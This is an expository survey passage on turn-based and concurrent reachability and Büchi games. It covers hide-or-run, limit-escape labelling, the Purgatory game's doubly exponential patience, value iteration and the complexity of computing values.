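The exact complexity of turn-based Büchi games lies somewhere between linear and quadratic. Jurdziński and colleagues described finding it as one of the most challenging open problems in the theory of verification. Some special cases are easier. De Alfaro and colleagues cite a subquadratic algorithm for Markov decision processes in which only player 1 has choices, and linear-time algorithms for those in which only player 2 does.

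*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) made the main advance on the general problem. The older method takes time proportional to n times the number of edges, where n is the number of states and an edge is a possible step from one state to another. A graph can have about n² edges, so the older method can take time proportional to n³. The newer method reduces this to n². The improvement carries over to almost-sure winning in concurrent games with a constant number of moves per state. If such a game has about n² edges, n² time is linear in its size. The gap between linear and quadratic time therefore remains in sparse games, such as the chain of gambles, where each state leads to only a few others.

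Nothing published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed it. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), from April, gives a quadratic bound for Büchi games, measured in operations on whole sets of states. *Rabin Games Revisited* (2026), from October, still solves them by repeating a linear-time reachability computation up to n times. The October list of AI-written results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, but no result specifically about Büchi or concurrent reachability games. Büchi games are a special case of parity games, but a quasipolynomial bound is weaker than the quadratic bound already known for them.

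There is no proof that quadratic time is necessary either. For many other problems, researchers have given conditional lower bounds, which show that a faster algorithm would contradict a widely believed conjecture. A common choice was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with k entries each. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), SETH held that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, so lower bounds that assume either hypothesis are no longer supported.

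The known conditional bounds in this area concern harder goals than a single Büchi goal. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) draws on earlier work that assumes SETH, but it studies games in which player 1 must visit each of several sets infinitely often. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) has bounds for Markov decision processes in which player 1 needs to achieve only one of several Büchi goals. These bounds assume a conjecture about detecting triangles in graphs, which the refutation of SETH does not affect. Neither paper's bounds are for almost-sure reachability, so the refutation does not change what is known about that problem. It has a quadratic algorithm, and there is no evidence from SETH that a linear one is impossible.

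## Winning with probability near 1 but never 1, shown by the hide-or-run game

The algorithm for almost-sure winning deletes every move that could take player 1 out of the safe states, however unlikely that is. The rules of the game fix the odds in the gamble state g, but in other games player 1 controls the odds himself and can make his total risk as small as he likes, but never zero. The standard example is hide-or-run, which de Alfaro and colleagues adapted from a game in Kumar and Shiau's *Existence of Value and Randomized Strategies in Zero-Sum Discrete-Time Stochastic Dynamic Games* (1981).

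Player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. Player 2 has a single snowball. In each round he hides or runs, and she waits or throws.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | play stays in the state hiding | play moves to safe, and from there to home |
| Player 1 runs | play moves to home | play moves to wet, a trap |

The target is home. No transition is random, and only the state hiding offers either player a choice.

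### What player 1 can guarantee

While play is in hiding, the history is just the number of rounds played, so a strategy for player 1 amounts to randomly picking, before the game starts, the round in which he will run. Let pₙ be the probability that he picks round n, and p∞ the probability that he never runs. These probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose player 2 throws in round n. If he picked an earlier round, he is already home. If he picked a later one, or none, she has wasted her only snowball and he can run home safely. He gets wet only if he picked round n, so he fails with probability pₙ. If she never throws, he fails only if he never runs, which has probability p∞.

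He should therefore spread his probability of running over many rounds. He can keep every pₙ and p∞ below any positive margin, so the value of hiding is 1. But these probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive, and she has a reply to every strategy that makes him fail with positive probability. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) describe her replies in *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games*. If he never runs, she waits forever, and if he runs with positive probability in some round, she throws in that round. The state hiding is therefore limit-sure winning but not almost-sure winning.

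A memoryless strategy can bring his probability of winning close to 1. If he runs with a small probability r in every round, then pₙ = r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ and p∞ = 0. The largest of these is p₁ = r, so her best reply is to throw in the first round, and he wins with probability at least 1 − r. Grobelna and colleagues give rⁿ as the chance that a throw in round n hits him, which is too small for every round after the first, but their conclusion is still correct.

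With r = 0.01, he guarantees a win with probability at least 0.99, but if she never throws, he waits 100 rounds on average before he runs. With r = 0.001, he guarantees at least 0.999, but the average wait in that case is 1,000 rounds.

He can shorten the wait somewhat by counting rounds. If he picks one of the first 100 rounds with equal probability, he still guarantees a winning probability of 0.99, but against an opponent who never throws he waits only 50.5 rounds on average and never more than 100. No strategy with the same guarantee has a shorter average wait, because none can give any round a probability above 0.01. With or without counting, cutting the risk by a factor of ten makes the wait about ten times as long.

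The guarantee 1 − r rises towards 1 as r shrinks, but at r = 0 the guarantee is 0, because she can wait forever. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, trace the lack of an optimal strategy to this jump and show that it can occur at values other than 1. The game by Grobelna and colleagues is a version of hide-or-run on slippery ground, in which player 1 can approach the value of 1/2 but not attain it. If he runs while she waits, he gets home, stays where he is, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3.

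### How player 2 spoils almost-sure winning

If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, she only has to choose the right round. A spoiling strategy has to work against all his strategies at once, so she too must randomise. Let wₙ be the probability that she picks round n for her throw, and w∞ the probability that she never throws. His probability of failure is then

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + … + p∞w∞.

This is positive for every choice of his probabilities exactly when all of hers are positive. She must have some chance of throwing in each round and some chance of never throwing.

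To achieve both, she has to make her throws rarer and rarer, and quickly enough. De Alfaro and colleagues use the waiting factor 2^(−1/2ⁿ) for round n. The product of all the factors is 2^(−(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …)) = 2⁻¹ = 1/2. If she waits with exactly these probabilities, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | She waits with probability | She throws with probability | Chance that she has not thrown by the end of the round |
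|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.522 |

The last column falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so if player 1 hides forever, he has a 1/2 chance of staying behind the hill forever. If he runs in round 1, he gets wet with probability 0.293. If he runs in round 20, the risk is only about one in three million, but it is still positive. Her strategy therefore prevents almost-sure winning, but no strategy of hers can hold him below a fixed probability less than 1, because the value is 1.

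The same idea gives the single spoiling strategy for an arbitrary game. In each confinement set that the almost-sure algorithm finds, player 2 uses the waiting factor as the probability of choosing among the moves that confine play, and otherwise chooses uniformly among all her moves. If player 1 sticks to the moves the algorithm left him, she confines him forever with probability at least 1/2. Whenever he tries a deleted move, she has a positive chance of playing the move that makes it dangerous, so she doesn't need to know when he will try it.

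This is a counting strategy, and de Alfaro and colleagues prove that no finite-memory strategy would do. Suppose player 2 has a finite memory, which she updates from the states she sees. While play stays in hiding she sees the same state in every round, so her memory eventually goes round in a cycle and her throwing probabilities repeat. Player 1, who knows her strategy, has a reply in either case:

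- If there is a round in which she throws with probability zero, he hides until the first such round and then runs. Either she has already thrown and he is safe, or he gets home in that round.
- If she throws with positive probability in every round, the smallest probability in the cycle is above zero, so she eventually throws with probability 1. He hides forever and lets her waste the snowball.

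He wins with probability 1 either way. More generally, de Alfaro and Henzinger show that if player 2 has a finite-memory spoiling strategy for almost-sure winning, then almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in that game. Once she fixes such a strategy, player 1 faces a finite Markov decision process, where he always has a strategy that attains the highest possible probability of winning. From a state of value 1, that probability would be 1.

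The amount of memory the thrower needs depends on the source of her randomness. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) calls a strategy hyperoptimal if it does strictly better than the value against every reply. In the paper's hyperoptimal strategy, the thrower throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, which leaves a chance of about 0.578 that she never throws. The paper also notes that she could instead toss one secret coin before the game. On heads she never throws, and on tails she throws with probability 1/2 in every round.

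She needs one bit of memory to remember the coin's result. The result on finite memory doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that memory depends only on the states visited, whereas hers also depends on a private random event. To somebody who cannot see the coin, each round without a throw makes heads more likely, so the chance of a throw in the next round falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. To produce the same probabilities without the coin, she would have to count the rounds without limit.

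Whenever player 1 cannot win almost surely, player 2 has a single strategy that keeps his probability of winning below 1 against every reply. This property is special to probability 1. Asadi and colleagues change the game so that a throw at a hiding player has half the effect of a hit, which gives him the same chance of reaching home as if a fair coin decided between home and wet. The value is then 1/2, and player 1 cannot attain it. Yet player 2 has no strategy that keeps him below 1/2 against every reply. If she throws with probability at most 1/2 in some round, he can hide until that round and then run, getting home with probability at least 1/2. If she throws with a higher probability in every round, he can hide forever and get home with probability 1/2.

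### Escape with a small enough risk

In the hide-or-run game, the almost-sure algorithm first discards the state "wet" and removes player 1's option to run, because player 2 might throw. Player 1 can then only hide, so player 2 can keep the game in the state "hiding" forever by waiting, and the second pass discards that state. The limit-sure algorithm must keep "hiding", so it needs a more lenient test for whether player 1 can escape.

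Let U be the set of states still under consideration and C a set of non-target states in U in which player 2 might confine play. For almost-sure winning, player 1 must have a positive chance of leaving C in one round with no risk of leaving U. For limit-sure winning he may take a risk, provided that he can make the ratio

(probability of leaving C in one round) / (probability of leaving U in that round)

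as large as he likes, whatever she plays. De Alfaro and colleagues call a state where he can do this limit-escape.

Take C = {hiding} and U = {hiding, safe, home}. If he runs with probability r and she throws with probability t, play leaves C with probability r + t − rt and leaves U, by entering wet, with probability rt. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/r + 1/t − 1, which is at least 1/r for every t, so it grows without limit as r shrinks toward 0.

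In the gamble state g, by contrast, gambling less often does not help. If he gambles with probability r and otherwise waits, he leaves g with probability r and falls into the trap with probability r/2. The ratio of these probabilities is 2 however small r is.

A program can test for limit-escape without trying out any probabilities. For a state s in C, it draws a graph with player 1's moves on one side and player 2's on the other. An escape edge goes from his move a to her move b if the two together may take play out of C. A risk edge goes from b to a if the two together may take play out of U. The program then labels the moves in rounds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In round i it does the following:

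1. It gives label i to each unlabelled move of player 1 whose risk edges, if any, all come from moves of player 2 that already have labels.
2. It gives label i to each unlabelled move of player 2 that has an escape edge from a labelled move of player 1.

It stops when a round adds no labels. The state is limit-escape exactly when every move of player 2 has a label. On the state hiding, the labelling runs as follows:

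| Move | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| hide | 0 | it has no risk edge |
| throw | 0 | hide and throw together lead to safe |
| run | 1 | its only risk edge comes from throw, which has a label |
| wait | 1 | run and wait together lead to home |

Both her moves have labels, so hiding is limit-escape. If the computation stopped after round 0, wait would have no label. Round 0 alone tests for escape without risk, so the almost-sure algorithm is the same computation stopped after that round.

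The labels also give player 1 his strategy. He picks a small ε, plays each move with label i > 0 with probability εⁱ, and divides the remaining probability equally among the moves with label 0. In the hide-or-run game, he runs with probability ε and hides with probability 1 − ε, which is the strategy described above with r = ε.

To see why this works in general, suppose player 2 plays a move b with label i. Player 1 has a move with the same label that escapes against b, and he plays it with probability about εⁱ. All of his moves that are risky against b have higher labels, because the program could not label them before b. The risk is therefore at most proportional to εⁱ⁺¹, so the ratio of escape to risk is at least proportional to 1/ε.

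Now suppose that some of her moves never get a label, and that she plays these with equal probability. His labelled moves then cannot take play out of C, since an escape edge from any of them would have labelled her move. Each of his unlabelled moves has a risk edge from one of her unlabelled moves, so his risk is always at least a fixed fraction of his chance of escape, whatever probabilities he chooses.

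A slightly larger game needs a third level. Player 1 can hide, creep or run, and player 2 can throw, aim or rest. Hiding is always safe, and it wastes her throw if she throws. Creeping gets him home if she aims, gets him wet if she throws, and has no effect if she rests. Running gets him home if she rests and gets him wet otherwise. The labels are 0 for hide and throw, 1 for creep and aim, and 2 for run and rest. With ε = 0.01, he creeps with probability 0.01 and runs with probability 0.0001. He must creep much less often than he hides, in case she throws, and run much less often than he creeps, in case she aims. If she always rests, he takes 10,000 rounds on average to get home.

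### The complete algorithm

The limit-sure algorithm of de Alfaro and colleagues runs in passes like the almost-sure one, but it finds C differently. In each pass, C starts as all the non-target states in U, and the algorithm removes any state that is limit-escape with respect to the current C and U until C contains no such state. It then discards states as before, but it never deletes a move from a state that it keeps, because player 1 may still need the risky moves on rare occasions. In hide-or-run, U contains every state during the first pass, so there are no risk edges and the test requires only a positive chance of escape. The pass removes safe and then hiding from C, which leaves C = {wet}. In the second pass, hiding is limit-escape by the labelling above and safe leads directly to home, so C becomes empty and the algorithm returns {hiding, safe, home}.

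When a state leaves C, some escape edges appear and no edge disappears, so every labelled move remains labelled. The program therefore doesn't have to repeat the labelling from scratch for every state, which would take too long. With suitable bookkeeping, it handles each move and edge only once per pass. A pass then takes linear time, so the whole algorithm takes quadratic time, like the almost-sure one. *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) adapts the construction to games in which one object can produce several others. Its algorithm also runs in polynomial time and takes its inner loop directly from limit escape.

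When player 1 has to pass through several risky states, using the same ε in all of them may not be enough. He may return many times to a state far from the target before he makes progress nearer to it, and the small risks add up. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore replace ε by ε^((M+2)ⁱ) in the i-th state, where M is the largest number of moves in any state and i starts at 0 for the first state that the last pass removes from C. With two moves per state, the base probabilities are ε, ε⁴, ε¹⁶, ε⁶⁴ and so on. Such probabilities sometimes have to be extreme, as in the Purgatory game discussed later.

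Earlier proofs had shown only that such memoryless strategies exist, but the labelling makes it possible to compute them. Bordais and colleagues also show that for every ε > 0, player 1 has a single memoryless strategy that attains the value from every state where that is possible and comes within ε of it from all the others.

Player 1 can no longer use a fixed running probability if he has to reach home infinitely often. Suppose that each arrival sends him back behind the hill and gives player 2 a new snowball. If he runs with the same probability r on every trip, she can throw at once each time, and he eventually gets wet with probability 1. In the strategy given by Chatterjee and colleagues, he lowers the probability after each arrival, fast enough that his chance of staying dry on every trip is 1 − ε. He now uses shrinking probabilities as player 2 did for spoiling, and he too needs infinite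 memory.

### Why the gap disappears in turn-based games

Running with low probability in each round helps player 1 only because player 2 must choose her move without seeing his. If she saw his move first, she would throw exactly when he ran, and he could never get home. If he saw hers first, he would win surely by hiding when she threw and running when she waited.

In every finite turn-based game, every label assigned is 0. If only player 1 has a choice in a state, player 2 has a single move there. That move gets label 0 if one of player 1's risk-free moves escapes against it. Otherwise it never gets a label, because all of player 1's other moves have risk edges from it and can't be labelled before it. If only player 2 has a choice, player 1 has a single move. If that move has no risk edge, it gets label 0, and so does each of player 2's moves that it escapes against. If it has a risk edge,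 neither player's moves get labels, because player 1's move can be labelled only after one of player 2's moves, and none of player 2's moves can be labelled before it. So escape with a small risk is possible only where escape without risk is, and the almost-sure and limit-sure algorithms give the same answer.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove the same result through strategies. In a turn-based game, player 2 has a memoryless deterministic strategy that spoils almost-sure winning. A memoryless strategy is also a finite-memory strategy, so the argument about finite-memory spoiling strategies applies.

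The restriction to finite games matters, as Bordais and colleagues note. Suppose player 1 walks along an endless row of booths and may stop at any one of them to gamble once, with probability 1 − 1/n of winning at booth n. By walking further, he can bring his chance of winning as close to 1 as he likes, but he has to stop somewhere, so it never reaches 1. This happens even though player 2 has no choices.

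### The four ways of winning compared

The table combines the results of de Alfaro and colleagues with those for positive winning. It gives strategies that suffice in every game, and expected times to reach the target from states that are not also winning in a stronger sense. To spoil sure winning, player 2 can play all her moves with equal probability, since she only has to make possible one infinite play that never reaches the target. Expected times are infinite for limit-sure and positive winning because, whatever strategy player 1 uses, player 2 has a reply that leaves a positive probability of never reaching the target.

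| Way of winning | Time to find the states | Player 1's winning strategy | Player 2's spoiling strategy | Rounds to the target | Expected rounds to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | linear | memoryless and deterministic | memoryless, randomised | at most the number of states | finite |
| Almost-sure | quadratic | memoryless, randomised | counting, randomised | no upper limit | finite |
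| Limit-sure | quadratic | memoryless, randomised, chosen to suit the margin | memoryless, randomised | no upper limit | infinite |
| Positive | linear | memoryless, randomised | memoryless and deterministic | no upper limit | infinite |

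## The cost of computing exact values, shown by the Purgatory game

The limit-sure algorithm gives player 1 strategies whose probabilities shrink very quickly from one risky state to the next. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, 2009) showed that player 1 cannot avoid such extreme probabilities in some games. Its example, Purgatory, is a series of linked hide-or-run games.

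In the story, Dante (player 1) has to climb seven terraces to reach Paradise. Each day Lucifer (player 2) hides a penny, heads up or tails up, and Dante guesses which. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever. The game can have any number n of terraces. On terrace i, the moves have these effects:

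| | Player 2 hides heads | Player 2 hides tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses heads | play moves to terrace i + 1 | play moves to terrace 1 |
| Player 1 guesses tails | play moves to a trap | play moves to terrace i + 1 |

Terrace n + 1 is Paradise, the target, and no transition is random. With a single terrace, the game is hide-or-run. Guessing heads corresponds to hiding, guessing tails corresponds to running, and player 2 throws her snowball by hiding heads.

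### How patient player 1 must be

Suppose player 1 uses a memoryless strategy and guesses tails on the first terrace with probability p₁. If there is only one terrace, he fails with probability p₁, as in hide-or-run.

Suppose we add a terrace on top. Let f be the probability that player 1 fails to climb the terraces below it when player 2 replies as well as she can, and let p be the probability that he guesses tails on the new terrace. She has two options there.

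- If she hides heads, he fails if he fails lower down or guesses tails at the top. The probability of this is f + (1 − f)p.
- If she hides tails, he cannot be lost on the new terrace, but each guess of heads sends him back to the bottom, where he has to run the risk f again. His probability x of failing satisfies x = f + (1 − f)(1 − p)x, so x = f/(f + (1 − f)p).

These two probabilities multiply to f, so the larger is at least √f. He can make both equal to √f by choosing p = √f/(1 + √f). To fail with probability at most ε on n terraces, he must therefore fail with probability at most ε² on the lowest n − 1, at most ε⁴ on the lowest n − 2, and so on down to the first terrace, where

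p₁ ≤ ε^(2ⁿ⁻¹).

His patience is at least one divided by this number, so it is doubly exponential in n. The same calculation shows that the value is 1, since he can choose suitable probabilities for every ε > 0.

With two terraces, for example, he can guarantee a winning probability of 3/4 by guessing tails with probability 1/16 on the first terrace and 1/5 on the second. If player 2 always hides heads, he wins with probability 15/16 × 4/5 = 3/4. If she always hides tails, he wins with probability 1, but he has to guess tails twice in a row, which takes 85 rounds on average. The next table gives the same figures for other numbers of terraces.

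| Terraces | Probability of guessing tails on terrace 1 | Average rounds to win if player 2 always hides tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 85 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 21,850 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | about 1.4 billion |
| 7 | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | about 4 × 10⁷⁶ |

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen prove that player 1 can't escape much sooner by watching how player 2 plays and adapting. Any strategy that guarantees a high winning probability, even one that uses the whole history, must sometimes give some move a positive probability of at most μ, where μ is tiny. Such moves hardly ever occur in a play much shorter than 1/μ rounds, so if player 1 could win that quickly, he could drop them and still win almost as often. This is a contradiction, because he needs those moves to guarantee a high winning probability. For seven terraces and a guarantee of 3/4, with one guess a day, they conclude that player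 2 can make player 1's expected time in Purgatory at least 2 × 10²⁵ years.

They also estimate that one particular reply of hers would keep him there for 8 × 10³⁰ years. An arithmetic slip makes this figure about ten times too small, since (0.25²/0.75)³² is 3 × 10⁻³⁵, not 3 × 10⁻³⁴. For practical purposes, they advise Dante to toss a fair coin each day, which gets him to Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

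Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen show that patience doubly exponential in the size of the game is always enough for both players, so no game requires much more patience than Purgatory. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) gives a variant, the Purgatory Duel, in which Player 2's near-optimal memoryless strategies also require doubly exponential patience.

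### What the graph algorithm avoids

The seven-terrace game has size 30, and the limit-sure algorithm solves it in two passes. The top terrace has the same labels as in hide-or-run. Once the algorithm removes that terrace from the possible confinement set, the terrace below it gets the same labels, and so on down to the first. The algorithm finds that every terrace has value 1 in quadratic time, without computing any probabilities.

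An algorithm can describe a near-optimal strategy using symbols ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on, each "sufficiently smaller" than the one before, as Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen point out. But the numbers that replace these symbols can be extremely long. For a guarantee of 3/4 with n terraces, p₁ is 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which has 2ⁿ binary places. With 30 terraces, that is more than a billion digits. So any algorithm that writes out near-optimal strategies with ordinary fractions or decimals needs exponential time in the worst case.

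### Value iteration

An algorithm that only estimates the value doesn't have to write down a strategy. The usual one is value iteration, which starts with an estimate of 1 for the target and 0 for every other state. Each iteration treats every state as a one-round game, where the payoff for each pair of moves is the current estimate for the next state, averaged if the next state is random. The value of this game becomes the state's new estimate. After t iterations, the estimate is exactly the highest probability with which player 1 can guarantee reaching the target within t rounds, so it approaches the true value from below.

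With one terrace and a current estimate of v, a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess of heads is worth v and a wrong guess of tails is worth 0. Player 1's best strategy is to guess tails with probability (1 − v)/(2 − v), which makes the new estimate 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching t/(t + 1) after t iterations. The estimate comes within one per cent of the true value, 1, only after 99 iterations. With two terraces, the first four estimates for the lower one are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 0.403.

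For seven terraces, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2011), in *The Complexity of Solving Reachability Games Using Value and Strategy Iteration*, report an experiment with strategy iteration. This related method keeps a strategy for player 1, computes player 2's best reply and uses the result to improve the strategy. After the same number of iterations, its estimates are at least as high as those of value iteration. For the first terrace, whose value is 1, it gave

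- 0.035 after ten iterations;
- 0.102 after a thousand;
- 0.194 after a million;
- 0.248 after a hundred million.

At that point the computer's floating-point numbers were no longer precise enough to represent the strategy. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen note that an estimate above 0.9 would need about 64 decimal digits. This agrees with the formula above, since 0.1 to the power 2⁶ is 10⁻⁶⁴.

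The full version of the paper proves that if the number n of terraces is even, the estimate is at most 3 × 2^(−n/2) after fewer than 2^(2^(n/2)) iterations of value iteration. With 20 terraces, the estimate is still below 0.003 after 10³⁰⁰ iterations. More moves also make the problem harder. In a version where player 2 hides a number from 1 to m, player 1 loses by guessing too high and returns to the start by guessing too low. Even when a single correct guess wins, the number of iterations needed grows exponentially with m. With ten numbers, reducing the error to one per cent takes more than 10¹⁶ iterations.

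A program could avoid this failure by running the limit-sure algorithm first and setting the estimate to 1 wherever the value is 1. This does not help if the game is changed so that Paradise admits Dante only if a fair coin lands heads, and he is otherwise lost. Every terrace then has value 1/2. The limit-sure algorithm shows only that the value is below 1, and the algorithm for positive winning shows only that it is above 0. Each estimate from value iteration is half what it was and comes one iteration later, so value iteration is as slow as before.

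### Knowing when to stop

Programs usually stop value iteration when two successive estimates are close together. Grobelna and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee accuracy. With one terrace, iteration t changes the estimate by 1/(t(t + 1)). A program that stops when the change falls below one in a million stops after 1,000 iterations, when the error is still about one in a thousand.

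A guarantee requires the method mentioned earlier, which improves an upper and a lower bound for each state until they are close. However, the upper bounds may never decrease, even where the value is positive. In the earlier slippery version of hide-or-run, for example, the state hiding has value 1/2. Suppose its current upper bound is u, between 1/2 and 1. If player 1 hides, he gets 1 if player 2 throws and stays in the same state if she waits, which the update counts as u. Running is no better for him, so the new bound is again u. The bound never falls because the update counts a win that he could put off forever.

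This can happen in an end component, a set of states in which the two players together could keep play forever and move between any two states. The 2025 algorithm of Grobelna and colleagues finds end components whose upper bounds are too high and lowers those bounds to what player 1 could get by leaving. Similar corrections already existed for Markov decision processes and turn-based games, but they were hard to extend to simultaneous moves because player 1 may have no optimal strategy. One earlier attempt sometimes returned upper bounds below the true value, and another failed to converge in games with end components.

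The new algorithm always stops with an error of at most ε, but it can still take doubly exponential time. In Purgatory, the upper bound of 1 is correct from the start, so the algorithm spends its time raising the lower bound. In easier games, the two bounds may come within ε of each other early, and the algorithm can then stop without relying on a worst-case formula for the number of iterations. It must also compute a second set of estimates and analyze end components.

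### Exact values

More iterations cannot always produce the exact value, because it may be irrational even when every probability in the game is rational. Take Purgatory with one terrace and change one rule: a wrong guess of heads now leads to the trap with probability 1/2 and otherwise to another round. The update then gives

v = 1/(2 − v/2), or v² − 4v + 2 = 0,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2, about 0.586. This game has three states and one random transition.

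Because a program cannot print such a value as a fraction, complexity theorists study a yes-or-no question instead: is the value at least a given rational number α? Etessami and Yannakakis showed that a computer can answer it in polynomial space, by translating it into a question about real numbers. In the example, the value is below α exactly when there are real numbers x < α and y between 0 and 1 with

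y ≤ x and xy/2 + 1 − y ≤ x.

Here y is the probability that player 2 hides tails, and the two inequalities ensure that neither guess gives player 1 more than x. An algorithm for the existential theory of the reals, which decides whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, can therefore recognise that the value is below α. It is harder to use the existence of a solution to show that the value is at least α. In the slippery game, for instance, every number from 1/2 to 1 satisfies the equation for the value. Asadi and Chatterjee proved in November 2026 that the existential theory of the reals suffices for this case too.

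The *OpenAI Math Collection* lowers the upper bound further, to the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes that is built on counting solutions and lies within polynomial space. It places existential–universal sentences in this hierarchy. These sentences have the form "there exist real numbers x such that, for all real numbers y, a given condition holds." Existential sentences are a special case, so deciding whether a value is at least α is also in the counting hierarchy.

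The square-root-sum problem gives another reason to think the question is hard. This problem asks whether √n₁ + … + √nₖ is greater than a given integer, for given whole numbers n₁, …, nₖ. A pocket calculator settles most cases, but the sum can be very close to the integer, and no one has proved a good limit on the number of digits needed to tell them apart. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen note that the problem is not even known to be in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short, quickly checkable proofs.

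A small change to the example lets a game encode such a sum. If a wrong guess of heads leads to another round with probability c instead of 1/2, the value is (1 − √(1 − c))/c. Setting c = 1 − n/k², with k² > n, makes the square root equal to √n/k. A random first step can then choose among several such games, with probabilities set so that every root has the same coefficient. The value of the whole game is a rational number minus a rational multiple of √n₁ + √n₂ + …, so a fast algorithm for comparing values with α would also give a fast algorithm for the square-root-sum problem.

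Asadi and Chatterjee also strengthened this hardness result by showing that the question is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive integer. The integer may have exponentially many digits. For example, squaring 2 thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee still describe whether the square-root-sum problem is in NP as an open question, and the October collection lists no result on it.

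### Approximate values

An approximation avoids irrational numbers and near ties, but until recently it had no known short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time. A natural proof would consist of a near-optimal strategy for each player. In 2004 Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed a result based on this idea, but their proof had an error. Later analysis of Purgatory showed that such strategies can be exponentially long when their probabilities are written as ordinary fractions.

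Floating-point notation makes these probabilities much shorter to write. The probability 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 128 binary places, but its exponent takes only eight binary digits. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, player 1 always has near-optimal strategies with short floating-point descriptions, but the known method of checking one needed an oracle for NP problems, an imaginary device that solves any such problem in one step. Their November paper removed the oracle, so an approximation of any desired accuracy always has a short proof that an ordinary polynomial-time program can check. This places the approximation problem in the class TFNP. It doesn't give a fast way to find the proof, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating values when the players move simultaneously.

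### Faster algorithms for turn-based games

For turn-based reachability games with random transitions, it has long been known that there is a short proof either that the value is at least α or that it is less than α. Several new algorithms appeared in autumn 2026, some of them quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size.

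The OpenAI papers concern mean-payoff games, in which each transition carries a reward and player 1 wants a high long-run average. According to Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, the papers cover deterministic games, stochastic games, and games that combine a mean payoff with a parity condition, which depends on the states that play visits infinitely often. The paper on stochastic games covers only turn-based ones, according to its title. Turn-based reachability games are a special case in which the target state gives reward 1 forever and all other states give 0.

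Soleymani and Farina also solve turn-based reachability games exactly in quasipolynomial time, but by a different method. They search for a point that an update like that of value iteration leaves unchanged, repeatedly shrinking a box that contains it. Their algorithm also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games, where players move simultaneously, but its running time depends on log(1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Asadi and Chatterjee explain that approximating undiscounted values through discounted games uses discount factors doubly exponentially close to 1. The logarithm is then exponential, so the method gives no quasipolynomial algorithm for games like Purgatory.

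In November 2026, Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information (turn-based games). *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, from the same month, treats the case with a fixed number of random positions.

The polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based reachability games also removes an argument that approximation is hard in concurrent games. Asadi and Chatterjee's tables list the lower bound that approximating a concurrent value is at least as hard as solving a turn-based reachability game. This was evidence of difficulty only while no polynomial-time algorithm for those games was known. The square-root-sum and PosSLP results apply only to exact comparisons with α, and Purgatory rules out only algorithms that write strategies out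 in full or proceed one round at a time. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating concurrent values therefore remains possible.

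## Changing the probabilities but not the possible outcomes

Two games are structurally equivalent if they have the same states, moves and supports. Only their transition probabilities may differ, and the same outcomes must be possible in both. The four-state game with q = 1/2 is structurally equivalent to the same game with q = 1/1000.

If two finite games are structurally equivalent and have the same target set, they also have the same sure, almost-sure, limit-sure and positive winning sets. To prove this, we run each of the four algorithms on both games side by side. The algorithms use the transition function only in the following tests:

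- The sure algorithm tests whether a support lies inside the set found so far.
- The positive algorithm tests whether a support contains a state found so far.
- The almost-sure algorithm makes both kinds of test.
- The limit-sure algorithm draws an escape edge when a support does not lie inside C and a risk edge when it does not lie inside U. It discards states with the same tests as the almost-sure algorithm.

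Both runs start with the same sets. If the sets match up to some step, the next test has the same result in both games because the supports are equal, so the next sets match too. By induction, the runs end with the same answer. The algorithms are correct for every finite game, so this answer is the winning set in both. The correctness proofs involve the smallest positive transition probability η, but they rely only on η being above zero, which is true in any finite game.

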